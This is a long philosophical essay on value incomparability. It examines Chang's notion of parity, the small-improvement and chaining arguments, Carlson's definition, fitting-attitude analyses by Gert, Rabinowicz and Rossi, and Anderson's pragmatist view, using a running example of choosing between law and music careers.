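The friend who said "Law would be the better career for you" was speaking English, so the English meaning of "better" helps settle whether her claim is true. It is less clear that this meaning settles how the careers themselves are related. Logicians sometimes call one theory at least as strong as another if it entails the other, and this relation leaves many pairs of theories unranked. Dorr and colleagues answer that this is a technical use of "strong" and not a real comparative. Even so, the relation exists, and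 logicians have good reasons to study it.

The same could be true of value. Improved law outscores law at every admissible weight, while neither law nor music outscores the other at all of them. Whether one option outscores another at every admissible weight doesn't depend on what "better" means, and this relation may be the one that matters. Dorr and colleagues report a similar reply from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who suggest replacing the ordinary notion of "better" with a more useful one that permits incomparability. Dorr and colleagues don't object to new technical terms, but they point out that philosophers stated the original problems in ordinary words, and that solving a problem about a new relation leaves the old ones unsolved.

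That is a fair reply if the problem is whether the friend's sentence is true, but it is less convincing for the person who has to choose. Suppose the way people use "better" happens to fix the weight on security at 0.52, which makes law the better career. If people used the word slightly differently, the weight would be 0.48, and "music is the better career" would be true instead. It is hard to see why this fact about usage should give anyone a reason to become a lawyer. Dorr and colleagues could say that usage also fixes where "rich" begins, and that being rich still matters. But nobody thinks it matters much whether a person is one cent above or below that line.

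## Is parity a fourth way to compare?

Suppose that Dorr and colleagues are wrong about "better", and that the three friends who disagreed about law and music all said something false. Chang denies that the two careers must therefore be incomparable, because they might be *on a par*, a fourth way of being comparable that she calls parity.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, rejects the Trichotomy Thesis, which says that if two items are comparable, then one is better than the other or they are equally good. She thinks the usual accounts of hard cases all assume it. People who attribute hard cases to ignorance hold that a career in law and a career in music are comparable, and infer that one of the three standard comparisons must be true. Believers in incomparability hold that all three are false, and infer that the careers are incomparable. Defenders of the vagueness view assume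 that the only thing that could be indeterminate is which of the three holds. If some hard cases are cases of parity, each of these accounts is wrong about them.

Chang begins her case for parity with the small-improvement argument, which she takes to show that the three standard comparisons are sometimes all false. That leaves open whether the items are incomparable or on a par. She intends her chaining argument to show that at least some of these items are comparable. She then argues, partly from what a coin flip can settle, that they are not borderline cases of the three standard comparisons.

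### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

The example is Mozart and Michelangelo, compared for creativity. Chang imagines a third artist, Talentlessi, a sculptor so bad that Mozart is obviously more creative. By improving Talentlessi slightly in one respect, then slightly in the same or another respect, and so on, we eventually reach a sculptor as creative as Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the argument premise by premise. In outline:

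1. None of the three standard comparisons holds between Mozart and Michelangelo.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative.
3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only slightly and in one respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
5. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
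6. So some fourth comparison holds between them.

Premise 4 applies what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. According to this principle, if two very different items are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable. She defends it as intuitively compelling. Talentlessi and Mozart are comparable even though one is a sculptor and the other a composer, so it is hard to see how a slight improvement in Talentlessi's sculpting could make them incomparable.

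In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) imagines a millionaire offering you $200 for your favourite old shoes. You judge that neither the money nor the shoes would be better for you, and that they aren't equally good, since $201 wouldn't be better than the shoes either. But $1,000 clearly would be better. Chang thinks that if $1,000 differs from $200 only in providing more financial security, it would be strange for the shoes to be comparable with the larger sum but not the smaller.

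### Is the chaining argument a sorites?

The chaining argument looks like a sorites, the form of reasoning behind the paradox about baldness. Mathematical induction also has this form, but it is valid because its terms are precise. Elson argues that the chaining argument is more like the baldness paradox, because "comparable with Mozart" is vague.

Chang anticipated the charge in her 1997 thesis. She answered that a sorites needs a word that comes in degrees, as "bald" does, and that nothing is more or less comparable with something else. But the number of hairs changes gradually in the baldness paradox, and the sculptors' talent changes gradually in her argument, so it isn't clear why "comparable" has to come in degrees too.

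In her later answer, Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative", "less creative" or "equally creative". She thinks that if all three are definitely false of the two artists, it cannot be vague whether they are comparable, unless comparability already includes a fourth relation.

Elson accepts, for the sake of argument, that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case, but points out that the vagueness could be lower down the series. The worst sculptors might be definitely less creative than Mozart and the best definitely incomparable with him. For some in between, it would be vague whether Mozart is more creative, so Chang's answer doesn't apply to them. Enough improvements would make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, but no particular one would, just as no particular hair stops a man from being bald.

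If "comparable with Mozart" is precise instead, Elson thinks the argument either begs the question or has no force against an opponent. A believer in incomparability who accepts a sharp boundary will say that one sculptor in the series is the last who is comparable with Mozart, and premise 4 is simply the denial of that claim.

A parallel argument supports Elson. Talentlessi is less creative than Mozart, and it is hard to believe that one small improvement could change that. But if no small improvement changes it, Michelangelo is also less creative than Mozart, which contradicts premise 1. So Chang must accept that Mozart stops being more creative somewhere in the series. Her opponents say that comparability ends at the same point. She could reply that replacing one comparison with another is a smaller change than losing comparability. Perhaps it is, but the feeling that a small step can't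 matter is just as strong in the parallel argument, where it leads to a false conclusion.

### Where could comparability end?

Some small changes do make things incomparable. Under the Pareto rule for distributions of wellbeing, one distribution is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Two distributions are equally good if each person is equally well off in both. Any other pair is incomparable. Andersson describes two distributions that differ only in that John is better off in the first, which is therefore better. If we make Jane slightly worse off in the first, the two become incomparable.

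Chang excludes comparisons generated by rules of this kind from her principle. Andersson thinks this exception should make us doubt the principle, since intuition was its only support and didn't reveal the exception. He also notes that Chang takes seriously the worry that enough change of one kind may cause a change of another kind. If that can happen, he asks, why couldn't a small change cause incomparability?

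The comparison with Talentlessi may also be easy because he is worse than Mozart in every respect, so we don't have to weigh one respect against another. If so, it tells us little about how Mozart compares with a better sculptor, who surpasses him in some respects and falls short in others.

The career model shows where such a series might break. Music scores 5 for security and 8 for fulfilment. Suppose that a series of law careers all score 4 for fulfilment, with security rising from 4, and that every weight on security from 0.4 to 0.6 is correct. At first music is ahead on both dimensions. Law overtakes it on security at 5, but music still has the higher total at every weight until law's security score passes about 7.67. At 7.6, music is ahead by 6.20 to 6.16 even at 0.6, the weight that most favours law. At 7.7, law is ahead by 6.22 to 6.20 at that weight, though music is still ahead at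 0.4. So a gain of 0.1 in security can end music's superiority.

Believers in incomparability can say that comparability ends at this point, and the arithmetic doesn't make that absurd. Chang can instead say that the careers beyond it are on a par with music. We can't tell from the scores which description is right.

### Does the principle prove too much?

Andersson has a more general objection. He argues that any difference between two things consists of a finite number of small differences, each in one respect. Mozart is comparable with himself, so if no small difference can produce incomparability, he is also comparable with Michelangelo and with everything else that can have creativity. This follows without using Talentlessi as an example, and Andersson concludes that the principle assumes what Chang set out to prove.

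Chang's principle covers only very different items, so it doesn't apply to the first steps away from Mozart. Andersson replies that if a small change can't make very different items incomparable, it surely can't make similar items incomparable. That seems right, but an argument doesn't beg the question just because its premises entail its conclusion, since the premises of every valid argument do. Someone with no view about Mozart and Michelangelo could find the principle plausible and reach Chang's conclusion from it.

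The objection does show how much the principle implies. This would not trouble Chang, since she argues in her thesis that no bearers of value are incomparable, though she says the chaining argument alone doesn't establish this. But anyone who thinks even one pair is incomparable already has a reason to reject the principle, and those are the people she needs to persuade.

### Parity is not a kind of tie

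On Chang's view, law (A) is on a par with music (B), and music is on a par with improved law (A+). But improved law is better than law, so those two are not on a par, and parity is therefore not transitive. Because equality is transitive, slightly improving one of two equal options makes it better than the other, but options on a par can remain on a par after one is slightly improved.

Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, gives a second reason why parity isn't transitive. If law is on a par with music, then music is on a par with law. If parity were also transitive, law would be on a par with itself. But everything is exactly as good as itself, and parity excludes equality. Parity can still carry over in some cases, since three careers could each be on a par with the other two.

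In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang explains parity by describing each comparison in terms of the difference in value between the two items.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one item? | Does it have a size? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better or worse | yes | yes |
| Equally good | no | no |
| On a par | no | yes |

If two items are incomparable, there is no difference in value between them, not even a difference of zero. Mozart and Michelangelo are creative in very different ways, so Chang thinks the difference between them has some size. But both are creative geniuses, and the difference favours neither. It might also be smaller than the difference between Mozart and Talentlessi.

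A difference that has a size but favours neither item is hard to understand. In 1997 Chang compared it to distance. Glasgow is 345 air miles from London, and that distance has no direction. Carlson objects that distance belongs to pairs of places, while goodness belongs to single items. One city can be further north than another, but it can't be "distancier". If we compare the cities by how far north they are, the difference does favour one of them.

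Carlson considers whether Chang could mean a difference in the quality of value instead of its quantity. But if things with different qualities of value never rank above or below each other, that sounds more like incomparability than parity. The same problem arises with Mozart and Michelangelo, who certainly differ in how they are creative, but not obviously by some amount of creativity.

### Rough and imprecise equality

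James Griffin and Derek Parfit had similar ideas before Chang. Griffin thought that some values are only "roughly equal", and that the roughness is in the values and not just in our understanding. Andersson reports Griffin's example of two novelists, one funny but not very insightful, the other full of insight but dry. Comparing them is hard when both are good. It would be much easier if one were hilarious and the other offered only minor insights, so the difference in kind doesn't make them incomparable. Rough equality sounds like parity, but Griffin later wrote that "rough equality is vagueness", so on his account it is not a fourth relation.

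Parfit meant something else when he said that the Novelist and the First Poet, in his example of the literary prize, were roughly comparable, or "in the same league". He later spoke of imprecision instead of roughness. One painful ordeal may be twice as bad as another because the same pain lasts twice as long. But if the ordeals differ greatly in both intensity and length, Parfit thought there was no precise truth about whether one was worse, or by how much, since no scale fixes how much intensity counts against length.

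He called two things imprecisely equally good if neither is better than the other, but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. Law and music fit this definition, because improved law is better than law but not better than music. Andersson objects that the definition doesn't show that such things are comparable. Chang agrees that it needs an extra condition, since incomparable things could satisfy it too.

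Parfit denied that imprecision is ignorance, and he told Andersson in conversation that it isn't vagueness either. Andersson can't tell imprecision from vagueness, because both seem to arise when the things compared are very different. They do differ in truth value, at least if vague sentences are neither true nor false. Parfit's definition requires it to be *true* that neither thing is better, so "law is better than music" is false, whereas on the vagueness view it is neither true nor false. But Parfit's examples don't show that the sentence is false rather than neither, so Andersson's complaint still has force.

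Chang accepts that many comparisons are imprecise. Achieving a lifetime goal contributes far more to a good life than eating a gourmet meal does, but it is hard to believe that it contributes exactly 6.4 times as much. The difference has a size, but no unit can measure it. Such imprecision is compatible with there being only three ways to compare, since the achievement is simply better.

Chang disagrees with Parfit about equality. In conversation he sometimes listed six relations: precise and imprecise versions of better, worse and equally good. Being imprecisely better is a way of being better, but imprecise equality is not a way of being equal, because it isn't transitive. Chang concludes that imprecise equality is a fourth relation, and that Parfit should have called it parity.

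She also holds that very different things can be equally good. Coffee with whiskey gives a sharp kick and coffee with chocolate a mellow comfort, yet you might enjoy them equally. Any noticeable improvement to one would then make it more enjoyable than the other. If so, we need a separate word for pairs like Mozart and Michelangelo.

### Carlson's definition

Carlson tries to make parity clearer by defining it in terms of "better than". He begins with a relation that he calls "almost better than". One item, x, is almost better than another, y, if x is not better than y and at least one of these conditions holds:

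- Everything better than x is better than y.
- Everything worse than y is worse than x.

Two items are then on a par if neither is better than the other and there is some third item that meets one of these conditions:

- It is better than one of them and almost better than the other.
- It is worse than one of them, and the other is almost better than it.

Suppose again that a career is better only if it scores higher at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and raise both of law's scores by 0.8. The improved law career ties with music at a weight of 0.4 and beats it at every other weight in the range, so it is not better than music. But any career that is better than the improved law career is also better than music. The improved law career is therefore almost better than music, and it is clearly better than the original law career. By Carlson's definition, law and music are on a par.

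The definition gives parity the logical features Chang wants without mentioning differences that favour neither item. But someone who thinks law and music are incomparable could accept every step of this calculation. She would agree that law and music fit the pattern Carlson describes but deny that the pattern is a way of being comparable. Carlson needs a strengthened version of the chaining argument to answer her. He admits that a committed defender of the Trichotomy Thesis would reject the first step of that argument, and he doesn't claim that any cases of parity exist.

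Chang originally called parity primitive, meaning that it cannot be analysed. Carlson defines it in terms of betterness, but even if his definition succeeds, parity may still be a fourth way to compare. We can arguably define equality in a similar way: two things are equally good if exactly the same things are better than each and exactly the same things are worse. Nobody concludes from this that equality is not a third way to compare. Chang says that a definition of parity need not reduce it to one of the standard relations. In Carlson's version, law and music are on a par partly because of how each compares with a third career, and neither is better than the other.

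Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that we can't represent items on a par by giving each an interval of value instead of a single number. The career model suggests one difficulty. Law's totals run from 6.0 to 7.0 and improved law's from 6.4 to 7.4. If overlapping intervals meant parity, these two would be on a par, although improved law is better at every weight. In the same paper, Chang replies to Joshua Gert, who doubts that parity is a distinct fourth relation. Wlodek Rabinowicz instead analyses parity in terms of the preferences a person may rationally have.

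The claim that there are exactly four relations is harder to justify. Chang holds that parity and the three standard relations cover every way of being comparable, but Carlson points out that she gives little support for this. Even if the chaining argument works, it shows only that some comparable things are not related in any of the three standard ways, so there could be more than one further relation.

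### A true answer that nobody expected

If law and music are on a par, the three friends are still wrong, but a fourth friend who says "They're on a par" is right. It is also true that the careers are incommensurable, but false that they are incomparable.

Calling two options "on a par" is meant to say more than that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang thinks things on a par are typically very different but in the same neighbourhood of value, and she gives careers in law and music as a likely example. Someone who believes the two careers are incomparable can accept that both are good, that neither is better, and that a large enough improvement to law would make it better than music, and deny only that these facts amount to a positive comparison. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears, and the chaining argument isn't strong enough to settle it.

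The question still matters for anyone who thinks, as Chang does, that a choice between two careers can be justified only if they are comparable. If the careers are on a par, they are comparable, so a justified choice remains possible. But neither career is better, so Chang has to explain how a person may choose between them, and she appeals to commitment.

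## Can value relations be defined by permissible preferences?

Chang describes parity as a difference in value that has a size but favours neither item, which is hard to picture. In 2004 Joshua Gert suggested a simpler account, on which two careers can be on a par only if someone who knows both could prefer either one without making a mistake.

The suggestion belongs to a tradition that explains value by the attitudes that fit it. An admirable person is someone we ought to admire, and a desirable thing is something we ought to desire. For comparisons, the attitude is preference. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, traces this idea to Franz Brentano, who held in 1889 that the better of two goods is the one it is correct to prefer. Philosophers call it the fitting-attitudes analysis, and with Gert's addition it defines three relations:

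- One option is better than another if and only if people ought to prefer it.
- Two options are equally good if and only if people ought to be indifferent between them.
- Two options are on a par if and only if people may prefer the first and may also prefer the second.

Earlier writers in the tradition considered only what people ought to prefer. Gert also considered what they *may* prefer. The definition of parity given here is Rabinowicz's simplification of Gert's. Gert's definition also required that two options on a par compare in the same way with every third option, so that anything better than law would be better than music too. Rabinowicz drops this condition because it excludes the typical case, in which improved law is better than law but not better than music.

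These definitions need some restrictions. They apply only to people who are familiar with both options. Gert takes a preference to be a disposition to choose, because defining it as the belief that one option is better would make the analysis circular. The reasons for a preference must also come from the options themselves. If an aunt promised you a fortune for preferring law, you might have good reason to prefer it, but that wouldn't make law a better career.

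"Law is better than music" then means that people ought to prefer law, so it can be true or false if claims about what people ought to prefer can be. Gert treats such claims as true or false, but he points out that someone could accept the same analysis and take "rational" to express approval.

### Gert's intervals

Gert supposed that preferences have measurable strengths, and he gave each option a range of permissible strengths. Suppose one option has a range from 10 to 40 and another from 5 to 30. A person may then favour the first at 30 and the second at 10, or the reverse, so she may prefer either. By Gert's Range Rule, one option is better than another if and only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. If the second option's range were 5 to 9, the first option would be better.

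Rabinowicz shows that this can't be right by comparing a trip to Australia with a trip to South Africa. Each trip is also available with a bonus of $100. The bonus makes each trip better than the same trip without it, but it doesn't make either trip better than going to the other country. No set of ranges fits these judgements:

1. Australia with the bonus is better than Australia without it, so the bottom of its range is above the top of plain Australia's. The same holds for South Africa.
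2. Suppose that the top of plain Australia's range is at least as high as the top of plain South Africa's. Then the bottom of the range for Australia with the bonus is also above the top of plain South Africa's, so Australia with the bonus is better than South Africa.
3. Suppose instead that plain South Africa's top is at least as high. By the same reasoning, South Africa with the bonus is better than Australia.

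So in at least one direction, $100 would settle which continent to visit.

Overlapping ranges of preference strength are more natural, such as 10 to 30 for a plain trip and 11 to 31 for the same trip with the bonus. We could then call an option better if both ends of its range are higher. But Gert's model lets people combine any strengths within the ranges, so a person could favour the plain trip at 25 and the bonus trip at 15, and permissibly prefer the worse trip. Rabinowicz adds that even without this problem, the revised rule can't represent some sets of six options that differ in three attributes.

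The ranges have two other awkward consequences. Two different options could be equally good only if both had the same single permissible strength. And two options could be incomparable only if one of them had no permissible strength at all, which would make that option incomparable with everything.

### A set of permissible rankings

Rabinowicz's remedy is to ask which rankings of all the options are permissible, instead of fixing a range for each option separately. For the trips, two rankings are enough. One puts both Australian trips above both South African ones, and the other does the reverse. Both put each trip with the bonus above the same trip without it. An option is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher, so each trip is better with the bonus. Every other pair of trips is on a par.

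Permissible rankings must be transitive, but they needn't be complete. Rabinowicz allows for a *gap*, where a person neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. She may still choose one if she has to, but without having resolved the conflict between her reasons, whereas an indifferent person has weighed them and found them equal.

There are therefore four possible attitudes to a pair of options: preferring the first, preferring the second, indifference and a gap. Each attitude is either permissible or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Rabinowicz excludes the combination in which no attitude is permissible, since he assumes that there is at least one permissible ranking. This leaves 15 possible relations. The most important are:

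| Relation of the first option to the second | May one prefer the first? | May one be indifferent? | May one prefer the second? | May one have a gap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better | yes | no | no | no |
| Worse | no | no | yes | no |
| Equally good | no | yes | no | no |
| On a par | yes | yes or no | yes | yes or no |
| Incomparable | no | no | no | yes |
| At least as good, but neither better nor equally good | yes | yes | no | no |

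Parity accounts for four of the 15 relations, because indifference and gaps can each be permissible or impermissible. Rabinowicz reports an example from David Braddon-Mitchell in which either preference is permissible but indifference is not: one may prefer analytic philosophy to continental philosophy, or the reverse, but indifference between them seems irrational.

The relation in the last row has no ordinary name. One example is the law career with both scores raised by 0.8, which ties with music at a weight of 0.4. People may then prefer law or be indifferent, but they may not prefer music, so law is at least as good as music and music is not at least as good as law. The usual definition would make law better, but law is not better here because people may be indifferent, so Rabinowicz has to give up that definition.

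The 15 relations are logical possibilities, and Rabinowicz doesn't claim that all of them occur. He finds it hard to give a convincing example of incomparability, because it would have to be impermissible to prefer either option or even to be indifferent between them. He considers *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother has to choose which of her children to save, and perhaps ought not to weigh the reasons for saving one against those for saving the other. He suspects that this requirement would be a moral one, and so wouldn't be evidence about the value of the options.

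By this test, law and music are almost certainly not incomparable, since few people would criticise someone merely for preferring one of them. But someone can agree that people may prefer either career and still believe the two are incomparable, by denying that this permission amounts to a positive comparison. Rabinowicz has given "incomparable" a stricter meaning, so much of the dispute about whether hard cases involve parity or incomparability is then about which meaning to use.

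### Two readings of the same weights

Suppose that every weight on security from 0.4 to 0.6 yields a permissible ranking of the careers. Improved law is above law in all of these rankings, but music's place varies:

- Below 0.45, music comes first, then improved law, then law.
- Between 0.45 and 0.5, improved law comes first, then music, then law.
- Above 0.5, improved law comes first, then law, then music.

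Music ties with improved law at a weight of 0.45 and with law at 0.5. Some permissible rankings place music above law, so it is not the case that people ought to prefer law, and "law is better than music" is false. Under supervaluation, the same weights are ways of making "better" precise, and the sentence is neither true nor false.

| Sentence | If the weights give permissible preferences | If the weights make "better" precise |
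| --- | --- | --- |
| Improved law is better than law | true | true |
| Law is better than music | false | neither true nor false |
| Improved law is better than music | false | neither true nor false |
| Law and music are equally good | false | neither true nor false |
| Law is better, or music is better, or they are equally good | false | true |
| Law and music are on a par | true | false |

The range from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't determine which column is right. The columns use different rules to get from the weights to a truth value. Supervaluation evaluates "law is better than music" at each weight, and gives the sentence no truth value if the results differ. On the fitting-attitudes analysis, a weight yields only a preference, so the sentence isn't true or false *at* a weight. It means that every permissible ranking has law above music, so one exception makes it false. For this reason, Rabinowicz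 (2011), in a second paper called *Value Relations*, warns against mistaking his model for supervaluation.

Chang's model also uses a set of rankings, but she treats each ranking as a legitimate evaluation of the options. Rabinowicz objects that if careers in law and music are on a par, it is incorrect to evaluate law as better, so it's unclear how that evaluation could be legitimate. Preferences avoid this problem because two people can prefer different careers without contradicting each other.

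The choice between the columns therefore depends on whether the fitting-attitudes analysis is true. Observing that well-informed people may prefer either career doesn't settle the choice. A defender of the vagueness view can say that people may prefer either because it is indeterminate which is better. Someone who thinks there is a single correct weight that nobody knows can say that either preference is reasonable, given what people know. Both would deny that this permission makes "law is better" false.

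Dorr and colleagues would add that no real comparative works like the first column, since they think the meaning of "better" guarantees that one of the three standard comparisons holds. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, reply by imagining a society in which people "stand higher than" their descendants and have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Two people from different families would often be unranked, though nothing about their ancestry is vague. This shows that a language could contain such a comparative, but not that English "better" is one, and Hájek and Rabinowicz allow that Dorr and colleagues may be right about the languages people actually speak.

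### How close is law to being better?

Hájek and Rabinowicz argue that incommensurability comes in degrees. In their example, it is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. It is perhaps a little easier to compare Einstein with Chopin, easier still with Schumann, and not hard at all with the mediocre Salieri.

They explain this by how far the permissible rankings agree. If nearly all of them place one option above another, the two are highly commensurable, and the first is *almost better*. When there are finitely many rankings, the degree to which one option approximates being better can be the proportion of rankings that place it higher. In the careers example, infinitely many weights are permissible, so we need a measure that specifies how much each part of the range counts.

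Assume that equal stretches of the range count equally. The whole range, from 0.4 to 0.6, has a length of 0.2. Improved law is above music from 0.45 to 0.6, a length of 0.15, so it approximates being better than music to degree 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. Law is above music only from 0.5 to 0.6, which gives 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. (The ties don't affect these figures, because a single point has no length.)

The result depends on this assumption. If we instead spread the measure evenly over the ratio of security's weight to fulfilment's, which runs from 2/3 to 3/2, the degree to which law is better would be 0.6 instead of 0.5. If we used the ratio of fulfilment's weight to security's, it would be 0.4. So whether law or music is closer to being the better career depends on how we express the weights, which seems to have nothing to do with the careers.

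Hájek and Rabinowicz choose a measure to fit the value judgements people already accept. They don't take its exact numbers seriously, and think that only the features shared by all suitable measures matter. One such feature is that improved law never has a lower degree than law when each is compared with music, because improved law outranks music at every weight at which law does.

The degree of commensurability between two options does not measure how true it is that one is better. "Improved law is better than music" is false at a degree of 0.75, and it would still be false at 0.99. Even a degree of 1 may not make such a judgement true. The law career with both scores raised by 0.8 has a degree of 1, because it ties with music at only one weight. It is still not better than music, because it is permissible to be indifferent between them.

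The degrees do help to explain why people make false comparisons. Suppose that there are four options and only three permissible rankings, listed here from best to worst:

- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three rankings place option 2 above option 1, two place 3 above 2, and two place 4 above 3. If we mistook "above in most rankings" for "better", we would judge each option better than the one before and infer that 4 was better than 1. But all three rankings place 1 above 4. With more options, the majority at each step can be as close to unanimous as we like.

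Hájek and Rabinowicz use this pattern to answer an argument from Parfit. In a series of populations, each is much larger than the last but has slightly worse lives, and each seems better than the one before. The argument implies that the final population, whose members' lives are barely worth living, is better than the first, whose members have excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that some of the populations are only almost better than their predecessors. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward, but argue that avoiding the conclusion this way has serious drawbacks, partly because a similar argument leads to the same conclusion from weaker assumptions.

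Degrees don't help us choose between the two readings of the weights. As Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge, a supervaluationist can use the same measure to say how close a sentence is to being determinately true.

### Preferring law without thinking it better

The analysis requires that people ought to prefer whatever is better. Michael Slote thinks that they may sometimes be content with what is good enough. In his example, a poor family comes to a hotel for shelter, and the manager gives them an ordinary room rather than the presidential suite, although he considers the suite better. Rabinowicz answers that the example involves two standards. The suite is better as accommodation, but the ordinary room may be just as good as a shelter.

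Another objection concerns a person who judges that law and music are on a par but prefers law. Rabinowicz's analysis permits this preference. But if she prefers law because she finds the reasons for it stronger, she seems to think that law is better, which contradicts her judgement that the two are on a par. *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations and the Preferences vs. Value Judgements Objection* (Rossi 2017) examines this problem at length.

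Gert had already insisted that "preference and valuation are not the same thing", in a passage that Rabinowicz (2007) quotes in *Modeling parity and incomparability*. A person's preferences show in what she is disposed to choose, and her valuations show in which choices she regards as permissible. Rabinowicz's first reply explains how the two can differ when preferences rest on reasons. Suppose she gives security a weight of 0.55. At that weight the reasons favour law, but she also recognises that a weight of 0.45 would have been equally justified and would have favoured music. She can therefore consistently prefer law and deny that it is better than music.

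This reply works well in the career model, where "law scores higher at 0.55" and "law scores higher at every permissible weight" are plainly different claims. It is less satisfying for someone who hasn't settled on a weight. She wants to know which career the reasons favour, but that depends on a weight she may permissibly set so that either career scores higher.

In his other reply, Rabinowicz redefines a preference as a difference between two attitudes, each directed at one option, rather than as a disposition to choose. To prefer law to music is to favour law more than music. A person can do that without comparing the careers, so her preference doesn't conflict with her judgement of parity. The change also makes preference transitive by definition, since "more" is transitive. Before, Rabinowicz had to derive the transitivity of "better" from a rule about which preferences are rational,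 although most philosophers take it to be a truth about what "better" means.

The analysis also makes incomparability easier to find. We admire Newton and Mother Teresa in such different ways that the degrees of our admiration may not be comparable. If this is true of every permissible way of admiring them, the analysis counts them as incomparable in value. But it then explains incomparable value by attitudes whose degrees can't be compared either, which may be just as puzzling.

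Rossi rejects Rabinowicz's replies. He proposes that we define parity by opposite preferences that are only *relatively* permissible.

### Does parity come back among preferences?

Gustafsson thinks Rabinowicz is wrong to define parity by what people may prefer. His 2013 argument, which Rossi (2014) sets out in *Sur la symétrie présumée entre valeurs et préférences*, relies on a principle of symmetry: every value relation has a corresponding preference relation, and vice versa. "Better" corresponds to preferring, and "equally good" to indifference. If parity exists, there should also be a fourth attitude, *preferential parity*. Two options are then on a par if and only if people ought to hold them in preferential parity, so the definition doesn't need to mention what people may prefer.

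Gustafsson supports the principle by pointing out that the arguments for parity apply equally to preferences. The small-improvement argument was originally about preferences, and the chaining argument could be adapted to show that a person who neither prefers one of two careers nor is indifferent between them has some attitude to the pair rather than none. Gustafsson claims only that these arguments succeed or fail for values and preferences together, not that they succeed.

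Rossi replies that it matters what preferences are. If they are value judgements, the symmetry is trivial, because holding two careers in preferential parity is judging that they are on a par. But the analysis would then define parity as what people ought to judge to be parity, which may be true but explains nothing. If preferences are something else, Gustafsson needs to say what preferential parity is.

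In a footnote to a later paper, *Value and Preference Relations*, Rossi (2015) identifies a gap in the adapted argument. In the terms of the analysis, the small-improvement argument shows that nobody is *required* to prefer law, to prefer music or to be indifferent. People may still be *permitted* to have any of these attitudes, as Rabinowicz says. To refute him, one would have to show that none of the three is permissible, which is much harder to believe about law and music.

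Rossi also argues that Gustafsson faces a dilemma. If law and music are on a par, and people ought therefore to hold them in preferential parity, it is hard to see how anyone may simply prefer law. Gustafsson wants to allow several permissible preferences, but Rossi argues that he can do so only by giving up symmetry.

Gustafsson is right that the pattern in the small-improvement argument occurs among preferences. But Rabinowicz can describe Raz's hesitant chooser as having a gap in her preferences. He would need a fourth attitude only if the chaining argument worked for preferences, which is at least as doubtful as whether it works for values. The career model does need to change, though, because every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 yields a complete ranking. If these were the only permissible rankings, her hesitation would be a mistake. To permit it, we have to add rankings with a gap between law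 and music. The two careers would still be on a par, because some permissible rankings would favour law and others would favour music.

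## What if comparisons rest on attitudes or practices?

On the fitting-attitudes analysis, comparisons can still be true or false, depending on which preferences are permissible. Other philosophers begin with what people do when they compare things. Elizabeth Anderson thinks that a comparison nobody has good reason to make is neither true nor false. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what companionship is. According to expressivists, someone who calls law the better career is expressing an attitude, such as a preference, rather than describing the two careers.

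### Comparisons with no use

Anderson is a pragmatist about value. She holds that to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, and that to value it is to have a favourable attitude towards it that is open to rational reflection. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, illustrates the view with a Cubist painting. On Anderson's view, for the painting to be beautiful is just for awe and admiration to be rational responses to it, and there is no further question whether it is "really" beautiful.

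Anderson treats comparisons in the same way. If comparing the overall value of two goods would serve no practical function, the comparison has no truth value. She calls this the "no good reasons principle" and calls such goods incommensurable. (Raz uses the same word, and Chang replaces it with "incomparable" when she discusses them.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests "indeterminate" instead, because on Anderson's view the three standard comparisons of these goods are neither true nor false. This isn't due to vagueness, since even a perfectly precise comparison would lack a truth value if it had no use.

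In one of the three kinds of case Anderson describes, the comparison is silly or boring, like a ranking of the ten billion greatest artworks of all time. Chang replies that a comparison can seem pointless in the abstract and still matter to somebody. The judges of a youth art contest may have to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti, and a charity may have to choose between funding a Bach concert and exhibiting a Picasso. Artistic merit needn't be the only thing that matters in these decisions. Chang can't think of any comparison that could never help with a choice. If every comparison could help with some choice, Anderson's principle never produces a gap.

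Anderson could answer that a merely possible use is not enough. But then "the graffiti is better than the doggerel" would have been neither true nor false until somebody announced the contest. That is hard to accept, because the judges are looking for merit that the entries already have.

In other cases, Anderson thinks it makes sense to leave room for whims and moods, such as when someone decides how to spend a leisurely Sunday afternoon. Chang replies that a person who may pick a dessert on a whim might still have good reason to compare the desserts' nutritional content. Anderson could accept this, since that comparison uses a narrower standard than overall value. Chang's more effective reply is that incomparability matters mainly when a choice has to be based on reasons, and these choices don't have to be.

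In Anderson's remaining case, which is the most serious, you can save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson says that people in this position ask what they owe to their mothers and their friends, not which is worth more. Some goods have a weight, and it makes sense to want as much of them as possible. Mothers and friends have a status instead, and each calls for its own kind of love. Anderson concludes that comparing goods with such different roles is incoherent.

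Chang replies that comparing two goods requires neither a common unit of value nor a rule that we should maximize value. One act can be better than another as a way of doing one's duty, whatever its consequences. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that the mother's life and the friendship can be ranked.

Someone who has to choose between law and music has an excellent reason to compare them. People struggle with this comparison because so much depends on it, not because it is pointless. The comparison therefore passes Anderson's test easily, and her principle gives us no reason to think that "law is better than music" lacks a truth value.

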